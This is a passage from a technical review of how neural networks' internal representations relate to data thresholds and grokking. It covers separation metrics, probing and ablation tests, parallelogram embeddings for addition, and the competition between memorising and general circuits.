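In a simple example, classes A and B have two points each. Every point has a first coordinate of 10, and only the second coordinate changes during the reorganisation.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | (10, 3), (10, −1) | (10, 1.5), (10, 0.5) |
| Class B | (10, 1), (10, −3) | (10, −0.5), (10, −1.5) |
| Best linear accuracy | 75% | 100% |
| Variance ratio | 4 | 0.25 |
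| Silhouette score | −0.25 | 0.47 |
| Cosine gap | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Cosine gap after subtracting the overall mean | −1 | 2 |
| Effective rank | 1 | 1 |

The class means are (10, 1) and (10, −1) before and after the change, and the overall mean is (10, 0), so B stays at 1. Before the change, each point is 2 away from its class mean, so W = 4 and R = 4. Afterwards, each point is 0.5 away, so W = 0.25 and R = 0.25, which means R has dropped sixteenfold.

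For the cosine gap, the two A points have a cosine of

(10 × 10 + 3 × (−1)) / (√109 × √101) = 97 / 104.9 = 0.924

before the change, and by symmetry so do the two B points. The four pairs that mix the classes have cosines of 0.982, 0.835, 0.980 and 0.982, with a mean of 0.945. The gap is 0.924 − 0.945 = −0.02. Afterwards the means are 0.995 and 0.978, and the gap is 0.02. Seen from the origin, all the points lie in nearly the same direction, so a change from overlapping to fully separated classes hardly registers.

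Subtracting the overall mean removes the shared first coordinate, and the same reorganisation then moves the gap from −1 to 2. Shifting all the vectors by the same amount usually doesn't affect what a network can compute, because the next layer can cancel the shift with a constant. Such a shift could therefore also make an uncentred cosine gap jump between two training-set sizes when nothing important had changed. Effective rank stays at 1 because the points lie on a line both before and after the reorganisation.

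### Separation in the last layer

The last hidden layer provides little evidence independent of the network's accuracy, because the network's final matrix is a linear classifier on that layer. The best linear classifier for the same inputs must therefore score at least as well as the network. If test accuracy jumps to 100%, the test classes must be linearly separable in that layer by then. Zhang and colleagues prove that in a network with one hidden layer, when the output weights are the best available after an update, training accuracy rises if and only if the hidden layer becomes more separable.

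The variance ratio has a similar problem. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, argue that a lower test variance is more or less necessary for a lower test error, since widely scattered vectors would produce noisy decisions. They also describe an artificial network whose extra final layers turn its decision into a vector with a 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others. With two equally common classes and the same accuracy a on both, grouping these vectors by their true class gives

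R = 1/(2a − 1)² − 1.

The share of the total variance that lies between classes is (2a − 1)². Both depend on accuracy and nothing else:

| Accuracy | Variance ratio | Share of variance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 99 | 1% |
| 60% | 24 | 4% |
| 75% | 3 | 25% |
| 90% | 0.56 | 64% |
| 99% | 0.04 | 96% |

If accuracy climbed from 55% to 100% as the training set grew, the variance ratio would complete half its fall when accuracy reached 57%, while the between-class share would complete half its rise only at about 85%. A researcher who plotted the ratio would conclude that the representation changed before accuracy did, and one who plotted the share would conclude that it changed afterward, even though both measures are transformations of accuracy. Evidence that the representation changed earlier or later is convincing only if the order stays the same under other reasonable choices of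 scale.

Separation in earlier layers, or by labels other than the answer, is a better test because a network can in principle reach high accuracy without it. The choice of label greatly affects the measured gap. Chang and colleagues trained a network to 96% test accuracy on a variant of their task in which one input affects the answer by two routes. Its highest cosine gap was 0.01 when they grouped the vectors by the hidden symbol alone, and 0.18 when they grouped them by the hidden symbol and that input together.

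### Training inputs and test inputs

A network can separate its training examples perfectly without learning anything general. Hui and colleagues note that one can build a network whose training vectors collapse completely onto their class means but whose answers to new inputs are random. As a less extreme, practical example, the review *Neural Collapse* (2022) describes image classifiers that all showed collapse in training but differed in test performance depending on the optimiser. However, *Memorization-Dilation* (Nguyen, Levie and colleagues, 2022) reports that memorising wrongly labelled examples loosens collapsed clusters.

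When Hui and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image network without attention, on more photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, the variance ratio fell on test images but rose on training images. The training sets ranged from 12,500 to 50,000 photographs, and each run stopped at the same very low training loss. A different network showed the same pattern on pictures of clothing. Hui and colleagues expect the training ratio to reach zero at every training-set size if training continues indefinitely, so its rise reflects when they stopped. A researcher who measured only training images would have concluded that more data made the representation worse.

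Sakamoto and Sato prove a bound on the gap between the within-class variance on training examples and its value on new data. The bound shrinks at a rate of about 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples per class, but it grows with the size and complexity of the network's weights, which can also change with the amount of data. Measuring the variance directly on test inputs avoids the need for this bound.

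### A joint sweep over training-set size

To compare changes inside the network with changes in its performance, an experimenter can train several networks with different random seeds at each of many training-set sizes, closely spaced around the expected threshold. The test inputs should be the same at every size and never appear in any training set. In modular addition, if (a, b) is a test input, (b, a) should be kept out of the training sets too. If each seed also gets its own random sample of training examples, the results will reflect variation from both the seed and the sample.

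Accuracy, loss and separation should be measured at the same checkpoint of each network, chosen in advance. In Ma's running-parity experiments, all 16 Transformers trained on one set of 1,280 examples reached 80% whole-string accuracy, then fell below 50% before recovering. Comparing a run's best accuracy with its final separation would therefore combine measurements from different states of the network.

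The scoring rule can also make the internal measure falsely appear to improve before performance does. Twenty epochs before those networks reached 80%, they got on average only 39% of whole strings right, but 89% of individual bits. Any smooth internal measure would seem to improve earlier than whole-string accuracy, so the comparison should include a score that gives partial credit.

One way to locate a rise is to fit an S-shaped curve,

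y(N) = y₀ + (y₁ − y₀) / (1 + exp[−(ln N − ln N_c)/w]),

where y₀ and y₁ are the levels before and after, N_c is the steepest point on a logarithmic axis and w is the width. Ma fits this curve to the share of successful runs, with levels of 0 and 1. The Transformers' width of 0.261 means that the share takes roughly a threefold increase in data to go from 10% to 90%. For a convolutional network, an architecture that combines neighbouring positions instead of using attention, the width was 0.090 and the corresponding increase about 1.5-fold.

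The quantity of interest is the difference between the two steepest points,

Δ = ln N_c(separation) − ln N_c(accuracy).

Both curves come from the same networks, so they share random variation that separate error bars don't account for. It is better to resample the runs at each size with replacement, refit both curves and record Δ, repeating this at least a thousand times. Suppose accuracy is steepest at 3,000 examples and separation at 2,700, which makes Δ about −0.11. If 95% of the resampled values lie between −0.18 and −0.03, separation is steepest first, with 3% to 16% fewer examples than accuracy. If they lie between −0.4 and 0.2, separation could be steepest with anywhere from a third less data than accuracy to a fifth more, so the experiment hasn't shown that the two coincide.

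If some seeds succeed and others fail in networks of the same size near the threshold, experimenters can also check whether the successful networks have better-separated classes. Wu and Papyan made this type of comparison on language models, varying only the seed and keeping the architecture and amount of training fixed. Models with more collapse still tended to predict better, so model size and training length can't explain the whole correlation. The correlation could still arise because accuracy and last-layer separation are so closely linked.

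The analysis should be repeated at every layer. In *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-III* (2026), probe accuracy was poor in a Transformer's early blocks and climbed faster after about the tenth. A sweep limited to an early layer might show no change, and picking the best layer separately at each training-set size would favour layers that scored well by chance.

Plots of the embeddings can't replace these measurements. A principal component analysis (PCA) plot shows only the two directions with the most variance, so it can miss a difference between classes that lies along another direction. t-SNE is designed to keep near neighbours together, so the sizes of its clusters and the distances between them can be artefacts of its settings. Chang and colleagues show a PCA plot as an illustration but calculate the cosine gap from the full vectors.

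### Testing whether the network uses the structure

Even if the two curves rise together, the network may carry information that it does not use in its answers. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image Transformers trained to count objects. In the middle layers, changing the vectors for image patches containing objects affected the predicted count, although probes could read the count from those vectors only weakly. In the final layers, probes could read the count accurately from the same patches, but changing their vectors no longer affected the answer. A plausible explanation is that attention had already moved the count to the token used to produce the answer.

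The direction a probe finds depends on how the probe is fitted. For independent directions, ordinary least squares gives each one a weight equal to its covariance with the target divided by its variance. A useful direction with covariance 0.5 and variance 1 gets a weight of 0.5, while an unused one with a chance covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001 gets a weight of 10. Ridge regression adds a constant to the variance in the denominator. A constant of 0.01 cuts the second weight to about 0.1 and barely changes the first. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compared probe directions with directions fitted to the results of interventions. Ridge probes selected by intervention closely matched the intervention-fitted directions, but unregularised probes tended towards directions that failed the causal test.

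*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) recommends reporting how well the activations predict the variable, how well the variable predicts the activations, and whether the probe still works under new conditions. These checks give more information about the form of the representation, but they don't show that the network uses it.

A direct test removes the structure and measures the drop in accuracy. If u is a vector of length 1 along the direction in question, the experimenter replaces each hidden vector h with h − (h·u)u and lets the network finish its computation. Removing random directions provides a control. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews experiments that removed grammatical properties from language models in this way. Properties that probes could read well did not always matter much for the models' performance. In *Decodability is Not Causality*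 (2026), removing features that mattered for both the probe and the model's output changed the model's answers far more often than removing the same number of random features. Removing features that mattered only for the probe changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour.

Removing the structure from a trained network tests its effect at only one training-set size. To test whether the structure changes the size at which performance jumps, the experimenter can repeat the training runs at each size with the embeddings fixed in the suspected arrangement from the start. If the jump then came at 1,500 examples instead of 3,000, and embeddings fixed in a scrambled version of the arrangement produced no such drop, the geometry would account for a large part of the data requirement. Embeddings copied from a network trained on more data would be a weaker test, because they could carry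 other information from the extra examples.

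## Arithmetic: enough examples fix the geometry of the embeddings

For addition, one theory predicts how the embeddings will be arranged and how many examples it takes to fix that arrangement. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Towards Understanding Grokking* for a network much simpler than a Transformer, then looked for similar behaviour in a Transformer.

### From equal sums to parallelograms

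The simple network learns ordinary addition, without wrapping around, of the numbers 0 to p − 1. It looks up a trainable embedding for each of the two numbers, adds the embeddings, and passes the total to a small MLP called the decoder:

answer = Dec(Eᵢ + Eⱼ).

As in the modular addition experiments, the inputs and answers are bare symbols. The decoder gets the same total from i + j and j + i, so they count as one example, and the full table has p(p + 1)/2 examples.

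Suppose the training set contains 6 + 8 = 14 but not 5 + 9, and the embeddings satisfy E₅ + E₉ = E₆ + E₈. The decoder then receives the same input for both sums, so it outputs 14 for 5 + 9 as well. The four embeddings are the corners of a parallelogram, with E₅ opposite E₉ and E₆ opposite E₈.

Training can force such parallelograms to form. If 6 + 8 and 5 + 9 are both in the training set, the decoder has to output 14 for both. Liu and colleagues assume an ideal decoder that never gives the same output for two different inputs, so its inputs for the two sums must be equal, which is the equation above.

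Every pair of training examples with the same answer therefore gives a linear equation in the embeddings, and these equations can be combined. Adding E₀ + E₄ = E₁ + E₃ to E₁ + E₅ = E₂ + E₄ and cancelling the shared terms gives E₀ + E₅ = E₂ + E₃, so a network also trained on 0 + 5 can answer 2 + 3.

However many equations there are, shifting all the embeddings by the same amount or rescaling them never breaks one. If no other freedom is left, the embeddings must be evenly spaced along a line:

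Eₖ = a + k·b.

### A four-number example

With p = 4 there are ten possible examples. Suppose the network trains on 0 + 2, 1 + 1, 0 + 3 and 2 + 2, and each embedding is a single number. Only 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 share an answer, so the only equation is E₀ + E₂ = 2E₁. Shifting and rescaling can put E₀ at 0 and E₁ at 1, which puts E₂ at 2. But E₃ could be anywhere, say at 7. For the unseen example 1 + 3, the decoder would then receive 8, an input that did not occur in training.

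Adding 1 + 2 to the training set fixes E₃. Because 1 + 2 has the same answer as 0 + 3, E₀ + E₃ must equal E₁ + E₂, so E₃ must be 3. The decoder now receives 4 for 1 + 3, as it does for 2 + 2, and gives the right answer. Adding 3 + 3 instead would not have fixed E₃, because no other pair adds up to 6. The threshold therefore depends on which examples are in the training set as well as on how many.

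Liu and colleagues measure this kind of order with the representation quality index (RQI):

RQI = parallelograms the embeddings form / parallelograms possible in the full table.

In practice, a parallelogram counts if its two sums match within a small numerical error. The four-number table has three possible parallelograms, from 0 + 2 = 1 + 1, 0 + 3 = 1 + 2 and 1 + 3 = 2 + 2. Only one exists when E₃ is 7, and all three exist when E₃ is 3, so the added example raises the RQI from 1/3 to 1.

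Embeddings that form a perfect line don't guarantee perfect accuracy. Once 1 + 2 is in the training set, the five unseen questions are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 1 + 3, 2 + 3 and 3 + 3. The network can answer only 1 + 3, because the answers 0, 1, 5 and 6 never occur in training. When Liu and colleagues predict accuracy from the embeddings, they therefore count an unseen sum as answerable only if it forms a parallelogram with a training example.

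They also work through p = 6, where they count 8 of the 21 examples as enough to fix the line. Their list includes 2 + 4 twice, so 7 are enough.

### The threshold for ten numbers

For p = 10 the full table has 55 examples. Liu and colleagues calculated the probability that a random training set leaves only the shift and scale of the embeddings free. It rises steeply around a training fraction of 0.4, or 22 examples. When they trained networks, the number of steps needed to reach an RQI of 0.95 also changed abruptly at about 0.4.

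This number comes from counting equations. Fixing ten embeddings up to shift and scale takes eight independent equations. A group of examples with the same answer gives one equation fewer than it has members, so N examples with s different answers give at most N − s equations. On average, 22 random examples cover about 13.7 of the 19 possible answers and give 8.3 equations. The average is 4.7 with 16 examples and 12.6 with 28. Some equations are redundant, so a particular draw of 22 may still give fewer than eight independent ones.

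With 22 training examples, on average about a third of the 33 unseen sums have an answer that never occurs in training. The simple network's embeddings can therefore settle into their final arrangement with less data than the network needs for 100% test accuracy.

The fraction 0.4 is specific to ten numbers, because the number of equations needed grows in proportion to p while the table grows with p². For p = 100, about 220 randomly drawn examples, or 4% of the 5,050, give the 98 equations needed, though a few numbers would probably still be missing from them. But in the finite-size test on modular addition, the critical fraction stayed near 0.4 for primes from 53 to 397, so the two values probably agree by coincidence.

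Real networks may need more data than the equations require because their features change too slowly. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) proves that two-layer networks need a constant fraction of the modular addition table while their features stay close to their random starting values. Networks that have learned new features can succeed with much less data.

### Why generalisation is slow near the threshold

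The same equations give a prediction about training time. Liu and colleagues replace the real loss with an "effective" loss that depends only on the embeddings:

ℓ = average of |Eᵢ + Eⱼ − Eₘ − Eₙ|² / Σ|Eₖ|²,

where the average runs over pairs of training examples with the same answer. Dividing by the total squared length prevents the embeddings from lowering the loss simply by shrinking to zero.

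If the embeddings move steadily downhill on this loss, any departure from the line splits into independent patterns, each of which shrinks as e^(−λt). The rates λ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Two are always zero, because shifting and rescaling cost nothing. The third smallest, λ₃, sets the pace of the slowest remaining pattern, which takes about

1 / (λ₃ · learning rate)

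steps to shrink to 37% of its size. The embeddings of trained networks took roughly three times as long to settle into a line.

If λ₃ is zero, the embeddings can still vary in some other way and the line never forms. In the four-number example, with the total squared length set to 1, adding 1 + 2 to the training set raises λ₃ from 0 to about 2.8. Also adding 1 + 3 raises it to 4, which shortens the predicted time by 31%.

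For p = 10, λ₃ is usually zero below a training fraction of 0.4 and increases on average above it. The measured training times fell with more data, as predicted, but matched the theory only roughly. Liu and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because the theory omits the decoder.

### What carries over to a Transformer

The calculated threshold, the RQI measurements and the timing formula all come from the simple network. Liu and colleagues also trained a decoder-only Transformer on addition modulo 53, with embeddings of 256 numbers, and tracked the embeddings over training time. While the network had only memorised its examples, neither PCA nor t-SNE showed any structure in them. When it reached perfect validation accuracy, PCA showed the embeddings arranged in a circle, and the first few principal directions contained enough information for 99% accuracy. The circle was therefore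 linked to generalisation over training time, but the experiment doesn't show that it appears at a critical training-set size.

The parallelogram equations can't produce a circle either. They require equal steps from each number's embedding to the next, and in addition modulo p, p steps must lead back to the start. Equal steps follow a straight line, so they can return to the start only if every step is zero and all the embeddings coincide. When the embeddings lie on a circle instead, adding the two embeddings in each pair of numbers with the same modular sum gives points on the same line through the centre, but at different distances from it. A decoder can still learn to give the same answer for all these points.

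Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest redefining parallelograms with a measure of distance taken from the decoder. The threshold would then depend on what the decoder had learned as well as on the training examples.

### Addition as matrix completion

Lee, Lee and colleagues directly measured a data threshold for ordinary addition in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) and proposed a different explanation. They trained NanoGPT, a six-layer Transformer with 10.6 million parameters, to add numbers of up to three digits, with each digit as a separate token. When the network wrote the answer in the usual order, accuracy levelled off at slightly over 85%, even with 10,000 examples. Accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% between 1,000 and 4,000 examples when the network wrote the last digit first.

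Reversing the answer makes each step simpler. The model writes the last digit first, which depends only on the last digits of the two inputs, and each digit it writes after that depends on two input digits and a carry. In the usual order, the first digit it writes can depend on every digit of both inputs.

To explain the jump, Lee and colleagues treat the addition table as a matrix M with Mᵢⱼ = i + j. M has rank 2, meaning it is the sum of two tables, each the product of one column and one row. Every 3 × 3 block therefore has a determinant of zero, so eight entries can determine the ninth. If the first two rows of a block are 2, 3, 4 and 3, 4, 5, and the third begins 4, 5, its last entry must be 6. Recovered entries can then help recover others.

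A standard completion algorithm, tested on n × n addition tables with n between 20 and 500, abruptly began to succeed once the number of known entries reached some multiple of n. Lee and colleagues compared it with NanoGPT on two-digit addition, giving both the same random entries of a 100 × 100 table. Each began to get nearly everything right at about 1,500 entries, or 15% of the table.

The matrix completion theory relies on the numerical values of the answers, while Liu and colleagues' equations depend only on which answers are equal. However, the equations assume that the network adds its embeddings.

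One way NanoGPT differs from matrix completion is that it can add numbers it never saw in training. A completion algorithm can't, because it can't recover a row or column with no known entries. Lee and colleagues removed up to 500 numbers from the three-digit training set, and the network with reversed answers still scored about 100% on sums involving them. The network reads numbers as digits, so it can apply what it learned about those digits from other numbers.

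Missing digits did more harm. When the training inputs had no 5 in the last position, the reversed-answer network scored 93% overall but 66% on sums with a 5 in that position. Removing 5 from the middle position lowered accuracy on the affected sums to 94%, and removing it from the first position lowered it to 85%.

The amount of data needed also depended on how the examples were written. With a short record of each digit sum and carry, the network reached 100% on three-digit addition with 2,000 examples, and with detailed working it needed only 1,000. When the examples only reversed the digits of the answer, it needed more than twice as many as with the short record. The addition table has rank 2 in every format, so rank can't explain these differences. Scoring each answer as a whole may also have made the jump look steeper, because these answers have several digits.

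Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024), in *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, trained a Transformer on matrix completion itself. Its answers were more accurate than those of a classical method that minimises the sum of the matrix's singular values, but their singular values had a larger sum, so the network wasn't carrying out that method. Its loss fell suddenly over training time, with new matrices at every step, so this experiment doesn't test for a data threshold. A match at 1,500 entries also doesn't establish that NanoGPT completes the table the way the algorithm does.

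### Freezing the embeddings

If generalisation depends on the embeddings' geometry, freezing them at their random starting values should prevent it. Salah and Yevick (2025) tested this in *Tracing the Path to Grokking* with a small MLP trained on half of the addition table modulo 53. The similarities between the frozen embeddings remained unstructured, and grokking did not occur.

This experiment shows that the network needed to train its embeddings under those conditions. It doesn't show whether their geometry was the reason, because freezing them also removes many trainable weights, and it covers only one training-set size. A useful geometry can also form in a later layer. *Let Me Grok for You* (Xu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) trained a feed-forward network on one-hot vectors, which have a 1 in a different place for each number and are all equally far apart. The network generalised after a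 delay. *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (AlquBoj, AlQuabeh and colleagues, 2025) points out that with one-hot inputs, the first weight matrix acts as a learned embedding.

Freezing the embeddings after generalisation tests whether accuracy depends on preserving their structure. In *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026), one-layer Transformers sometimes lost accuracy long after they had generalised. Freezing the embeddings and the final matrix about 2,000 steps after generalisation kept accuracy at 95% or above at all 4,519 checks across five runs.

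The same intervention works less well in two-layer Transformers, where stable embeddings are not enough to preserve generalisation. *Beyond Embedding Transfer* (Jia, 2026) reports that it cut the largest later fall in accuracy from 22 percentage points to 0.6 in one-layer networks, but only from 81 to 65 in two-layer ones. Freezing the first layer as well reduced the two-layer fall to about 1 point.

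### Supplying a geometry from the start

Xu and colleagues also trained feed-forward networks on 25% of the addition table modulo 113, using embeddings whose structure they chose in advance. With Fourier embeddings, which place each number on several circles using sines and cosines, the network generalised as it fit its training set. Binary codes gave steady progress, while one-hot vectors and general-purpose embeddings from OpenAI led to a long delay before generalisation. This is stronger evidence than freezing because the number of examples stayed the same and the Fourier embeddings came from a formula rather than a network trained on extra data.

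However, the geometry has to suit the task. Binary codes did not remove the abrupt transition in modular multiplication. AlquBoj and colleagues found a similar contrast when they fed the numbers directly into an MLP, with no embedding layer. The network learned addition without delay but failed to generalise on multiplication. The raw numbers already lie in order along a line, which helps with addition but not with multiplication, even though multiplying non-zero numbers modulo a prime p is the same task as adding modulo p − 1 with the numbers relabelled. Once the MLP had trainable embeddings, it learned both.

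Xu and colleagues' main method, GrokTransfer, obtains an embedding from a weaker network trained on the same examples, so any benefit can't come from additional data. In one experiment they stopped a small feed-forward network at 30% test accuracy and used its embedding to initialise an eight-layer Transformer. The Transformer generalised with little delay, and training both networks took about a fifth of the time needed to train the Transformer from scratch. In a separate test on feed-forward networks, embeddings taken before the weaker network had generalised were much less useful. These runs all used 25% of the table, so they show that the method speeds up generalisation, but not that it lowers the data threshold.

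*Acceleration of Grokking in Learning Arithmetic Operations via Kolmogorov-Arnold Representation* (2024) comes closer to testing the threshold. In adding three inputs, networks with ordinary embeddings failed to generalise with either 10,000 or 100,000 examples, reaching final accuracies of 32% and 55%. Networks with transferred embeddings generalised at both sizes, after about 29,500 and 1,100 steps. Under that training budget, transfer therefore lowered the critical size from above 100,000 examples to 10,000 or fewer. The gain may partly reflect other information in the embeddings, and two sizes are too few to show how steep either learning curve was.

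Parts of the source network other than the embeddings can also be useful to copy. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), frozen embeddings from an addition network sped up learning of expressions such as 2a + b. For ab + b, transferring the Transformer from a multiplication network helped instead.

To compare the parts systematically, Jia took components from one-layer Transformers that had learned a + b modulo 113 and put them into new ones learning 2a + b from 20% of the pairs. The table gives the results for 12 seeds. "Middle" means the attention and MLP, and "readout" means the final matrix.

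| Components copied | Runs that reached stable 90% accuracy | Mean steps, counting failures as 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 27,950 |
| Middle | 0 | 30,000 |
| Embeddings | 12 | 4,221 |
| Readout | 12 | 2,596 |
| Embeddings and readout | 12 | 1,675 |
| Embeddings and middle | 12 | 1,354 |
| Readout and middle | 12 | 1,158 |
| All three | 12 | 1,058 |

Copying only the embeddings made every run succeed, but so did copying only the readout, and copying the readout and middle together worked almost as well as copying the full set. In two-layer networks, however, leaving out the embeddings while copying everything else lowered average test accuracy over the first 5,000 steps by about 90 percentage points.

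Scale also mattered. In the one-layer experiment, Jia rescaled each copied component to the size of the randomly initialised one it replaced. Without rescaling, a network given only the copied embeddings took about 18,000 steps to generalise instead of 4,221, even though the embeddings were arranged in the same way. Good geometry can therefore cause faster generalisation, but it isn't the only cause, and its effect depends on the rest of the network. There is much weaker evidence that good geometry reduces the number of examples needed.

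### Other geometries that solve the task

Networks can also add using arrangements of embeddings that the parallelogram theory doesn't predict. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one-layer Transformers on addition modulo 59. Most of the embeddings formed circles, but the networks used them in different ways. In the "Clock" algorithm, the network multiplies coordinates to add the angles of the two inputs. In the "Pizza" algorithm, it averages the two embeddings and uses the direction from the circle's centre to their midpoint.

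The Pizza algorithm works poorly when two numbers lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is close to the centre. Using several circles compensates for this, since different pairs are opposite on each. One such network scored 32.8% with a single circle and 91.4% with three. A plot of the embeddings can't distinguish between Clock and Pizza, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that they are versions of one more abstract algorithm. Zhong and colleagues also found networks whose embeddings lay on lines or looping curves.

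Models can also learn ordinary addition with number embeddings that don't form a simple line. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) studied GPT-2 models adding numbers up to 260. The embeddings learned from text contained repeating patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10, which helped the models determine the exact answer after estimating its size. A model trained from scratch on addition lacked these patterns and was less accurate, but starting it with the pre-trained embeddings raised its test accuracy to 100%. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that larger language models represent numbers on a helix, which combines a line with circles. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), the representations learned for addition also depend on how the model splits numbers into tokens and, when each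 number is a single token, on the optimiser.

A network with a low RQI can still have useful structure. Liu and colleagues note that if embeddings were evenly spaced in one dimension and random in all the others, the RQI would be close to zero, but a decoder that ignored the random dimensions could still generalise. In an experiment on permutations of three objects, networks also did better than predicted from the parallelograms in their embeddings, so they must have had some other way to generalise.

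Enough data doesn't guarantee that training will produce a good geometry. A real decoder can give the same answer to many different inputs, so it can fit two equal sums without their embeddings forming a parallelogram. Liu and colleagues trained networks on 45 of the 55 sums for p = 10, about twice the predicted threshold. The networks generalised promptly, grokked, only memorised, or failed to fit the training set, depending on the decoder's learning rate and weight decay. *GenEFT* (2024), which models embeddings as interacting particles, also finds a boundary between memorisation and generalisation that depends on learning rates when the training fraction is fixed at 0.6.

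## Memorised and general solutions compete, and data size decides between them

A network can still memorise its training set when the examples are sufficient to determine a rule. The parallelogram equations show which embeddings would solve addition, but not why training would replace a memorised solution that already fits every example. In several theories, memorised and general solutions compete inside one network, and the amount of data affects which one the network ends up using.

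### Less data, longer delay

In the original grokking experiments, shrinking the training set mainly increased the number of training steps needed to generalise. In the most extreme example, Power and colleagues trained a small Transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97. The network fitted its training examples within 1,000 steps but barely generalised before 100,000, and it needed nearly a million to get almost all the held-out examples right.

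They used the permutation task to measure how this delay depends on the amount of data, with seven seeds per training-set size. As the training set shrank, the time needed to fit it stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and tended to fall, but the time needed to generalise rose steeply. Over this range, the networks still eventually reached 100% test accuracy.

Because training time was limited, these experiments can't show whether there is a training-set size below which no amount of training would help. They also don't show how the network's internal structure depends on the amount of data. Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of networks that had generalised, and in modular addition these formed a circle. They did not show the same plots for networks that had not generalised, so the two can't be compared.

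### What a memorised example costs

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue that a lower limit exists. They use "circuit" for any internal mechanism that turns inputs into logits. A memorising circuit and a general circuit can both fit the training set, but they need weights of different overall size to do so.

Once the network gets every training example right, it can still lower its loss by raising the correct logits further above the others. This usually requires larger weights, which weight decay penalises. An efficient circuit produces large logits from small weights, so training with weight decay tends to strengthen it and weaken a less efficient one.

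Adding a training example doesn't change the efficiency of a general circuit, because the circuit already gives the right answer. A memorising circuit usually needs extra weight to store the new example. Memorisation should therefore be more efficient than the general circuit for very small training sets and less efficient for large ones. Varma and colleagues call the size at which the two circuits are equally efficient the critical dataset size. This definition differs from those based on a target accuracy, although the sizes they give should be related.

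An example with invented numbers shows where the crossing comes from. Suppose that, to raise the correct logits by a given amount, the general circuit needs squared weights that sum to 300 whatever the size of the training set, while the memorising circuit needs a sum of 0.3 per training example. With N training examples, the two sums are equal when 0.3N = 300, so N = 1,000.

| Training examples | Cost of memorising circuit | Cost of general circuit | General circuit's share of the output in the cheapest mixture |
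|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 150 | 300 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 300 | 50% |
| 2,000 | 600 | 300 | 67% |
| 5,000 | 1,500 | 300 | 83% |

Doubling the strength of weight decay doubles the penalty on both circuits, so the crossing stays at 1,000.

The last column assumes that a circuit's output is proportional to its weights. Halving the output then cuts the weight penalty to a quarter, so at N = 1,000 an equal mixture has a penalty of 75 + 75 = 150, half that of either circuit alone. The balance between the two circuits shifts gradually as N grows.

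In a deeper circuit, the effect of scaling up every weight compounds across layers. If the output grows with the cube of the weights, producing half of it takes 63% of the weight penalty. An equal mixture of the two circuits then has a penalty of 378, compared with 300 for one circuit alone, so the lowest-penalty solution switches abruptly from one circuit to the other. Varma and colleagues prove that their simplified model allows both gradual and abrupt switches, so their theory predicts a crossing point but not whether accuracy should jump there.

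Efficiency explains the delay in grokking only if the general circuit also takes longer to learn. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, where training adjusted only each table's strength. When the general table was more efficient but slower to learn, test loss fell late. The delay disappeared when both tables learned at the same speed, and test loss stayed high when the general table was less efficient.

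They also measured efficiency in one-layer Transformers on addition modulo 113. They trained the memorising networks on examples with random answers, which can only be memorised. For the general networks, they used large training sets and checked that over 95% of the size of the logits came from the trigonometric pattern that the known solution produces. As N grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to produce the same logit, but the general networks did not. Efficiency also varied considerably between seeds, so the crossing point may differ between runs.

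### Taking examples away again

If memorisation is more efficient below the critical size, a network that has generalised should lose that ability when most of its training data is removed. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on the full addition table, then continued training on subsets of seven sizes, from 390 to 1,494 examples (about 3% to 12% of the table), with ten seeds per size. The networks kept fitting the remaining examples, but with the smallest subsets their accuracy on the rest of the table fell almost to zero. At intermediate sizes it fell only partway before levelling off.

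The networks saw no new examples in the second stage, so new examples can't have overwritten what they had learned. The curves for different strengths of weight decay also nearly coincided, as the theory predicts. But Power and colleagues found that weight decay greatly reduced the data needed, and in the finite-size experiments on modular addition it moved the boundary. Those experiments started from random weights and stopped after a fixed number of steps, so weight decay could change the result by making generalisation faster. Ungrokking experiments start from a general solution and test whether the network keeps it.

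Varma and colleagues also measured the balance between the two solutions. In modular addition, the general solution gives answer c a logit built from terms of the form

cos( 2πk(a + b − c) / 113 ),

where k is a whole number from 1 to 56. They separated the part of each network's logits that fits this pattern and attributed the rest to memorisation. After ungrokking, the ratio of the general part to the memorised part, measured on the correct answer, rose steadily with N over six orders of magnitude. Among networks with weights of similar overall size, final test accuracy also rose smoothly.

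This measurement spans the threshold and shows the balance changing gradually, with no sudden reorganisation. It has two weaknesses as evidence about representations. Logits are the network's output, so they are closely tied to accuracy. The method also tends to overestimate the general part, because both circuits raise the correct logit on training examples.

### Networks that stop part-way

A network trained from scratch near the critical training-set size might settle on a mixture of the two solutions. Varma and colleagues looked for this by training ten networks at each of 20 training-set sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. In at least 6 of the 200 runs, test accuracy rose late and ended at an intermediate level (83% in one run), a pattern they call semi-grokking.

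In other runs, test accuracy stalled and then rose again. With 1,532 examples, one network reached about 55% test accuracy after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100%. The overall size of its weights dropped at the same time. Varma and colleagues suspect that training had found a more efficient general circuit, but did not identify it. Some of the runs that ended with partial test accuracy might also have generalised fully with more time.

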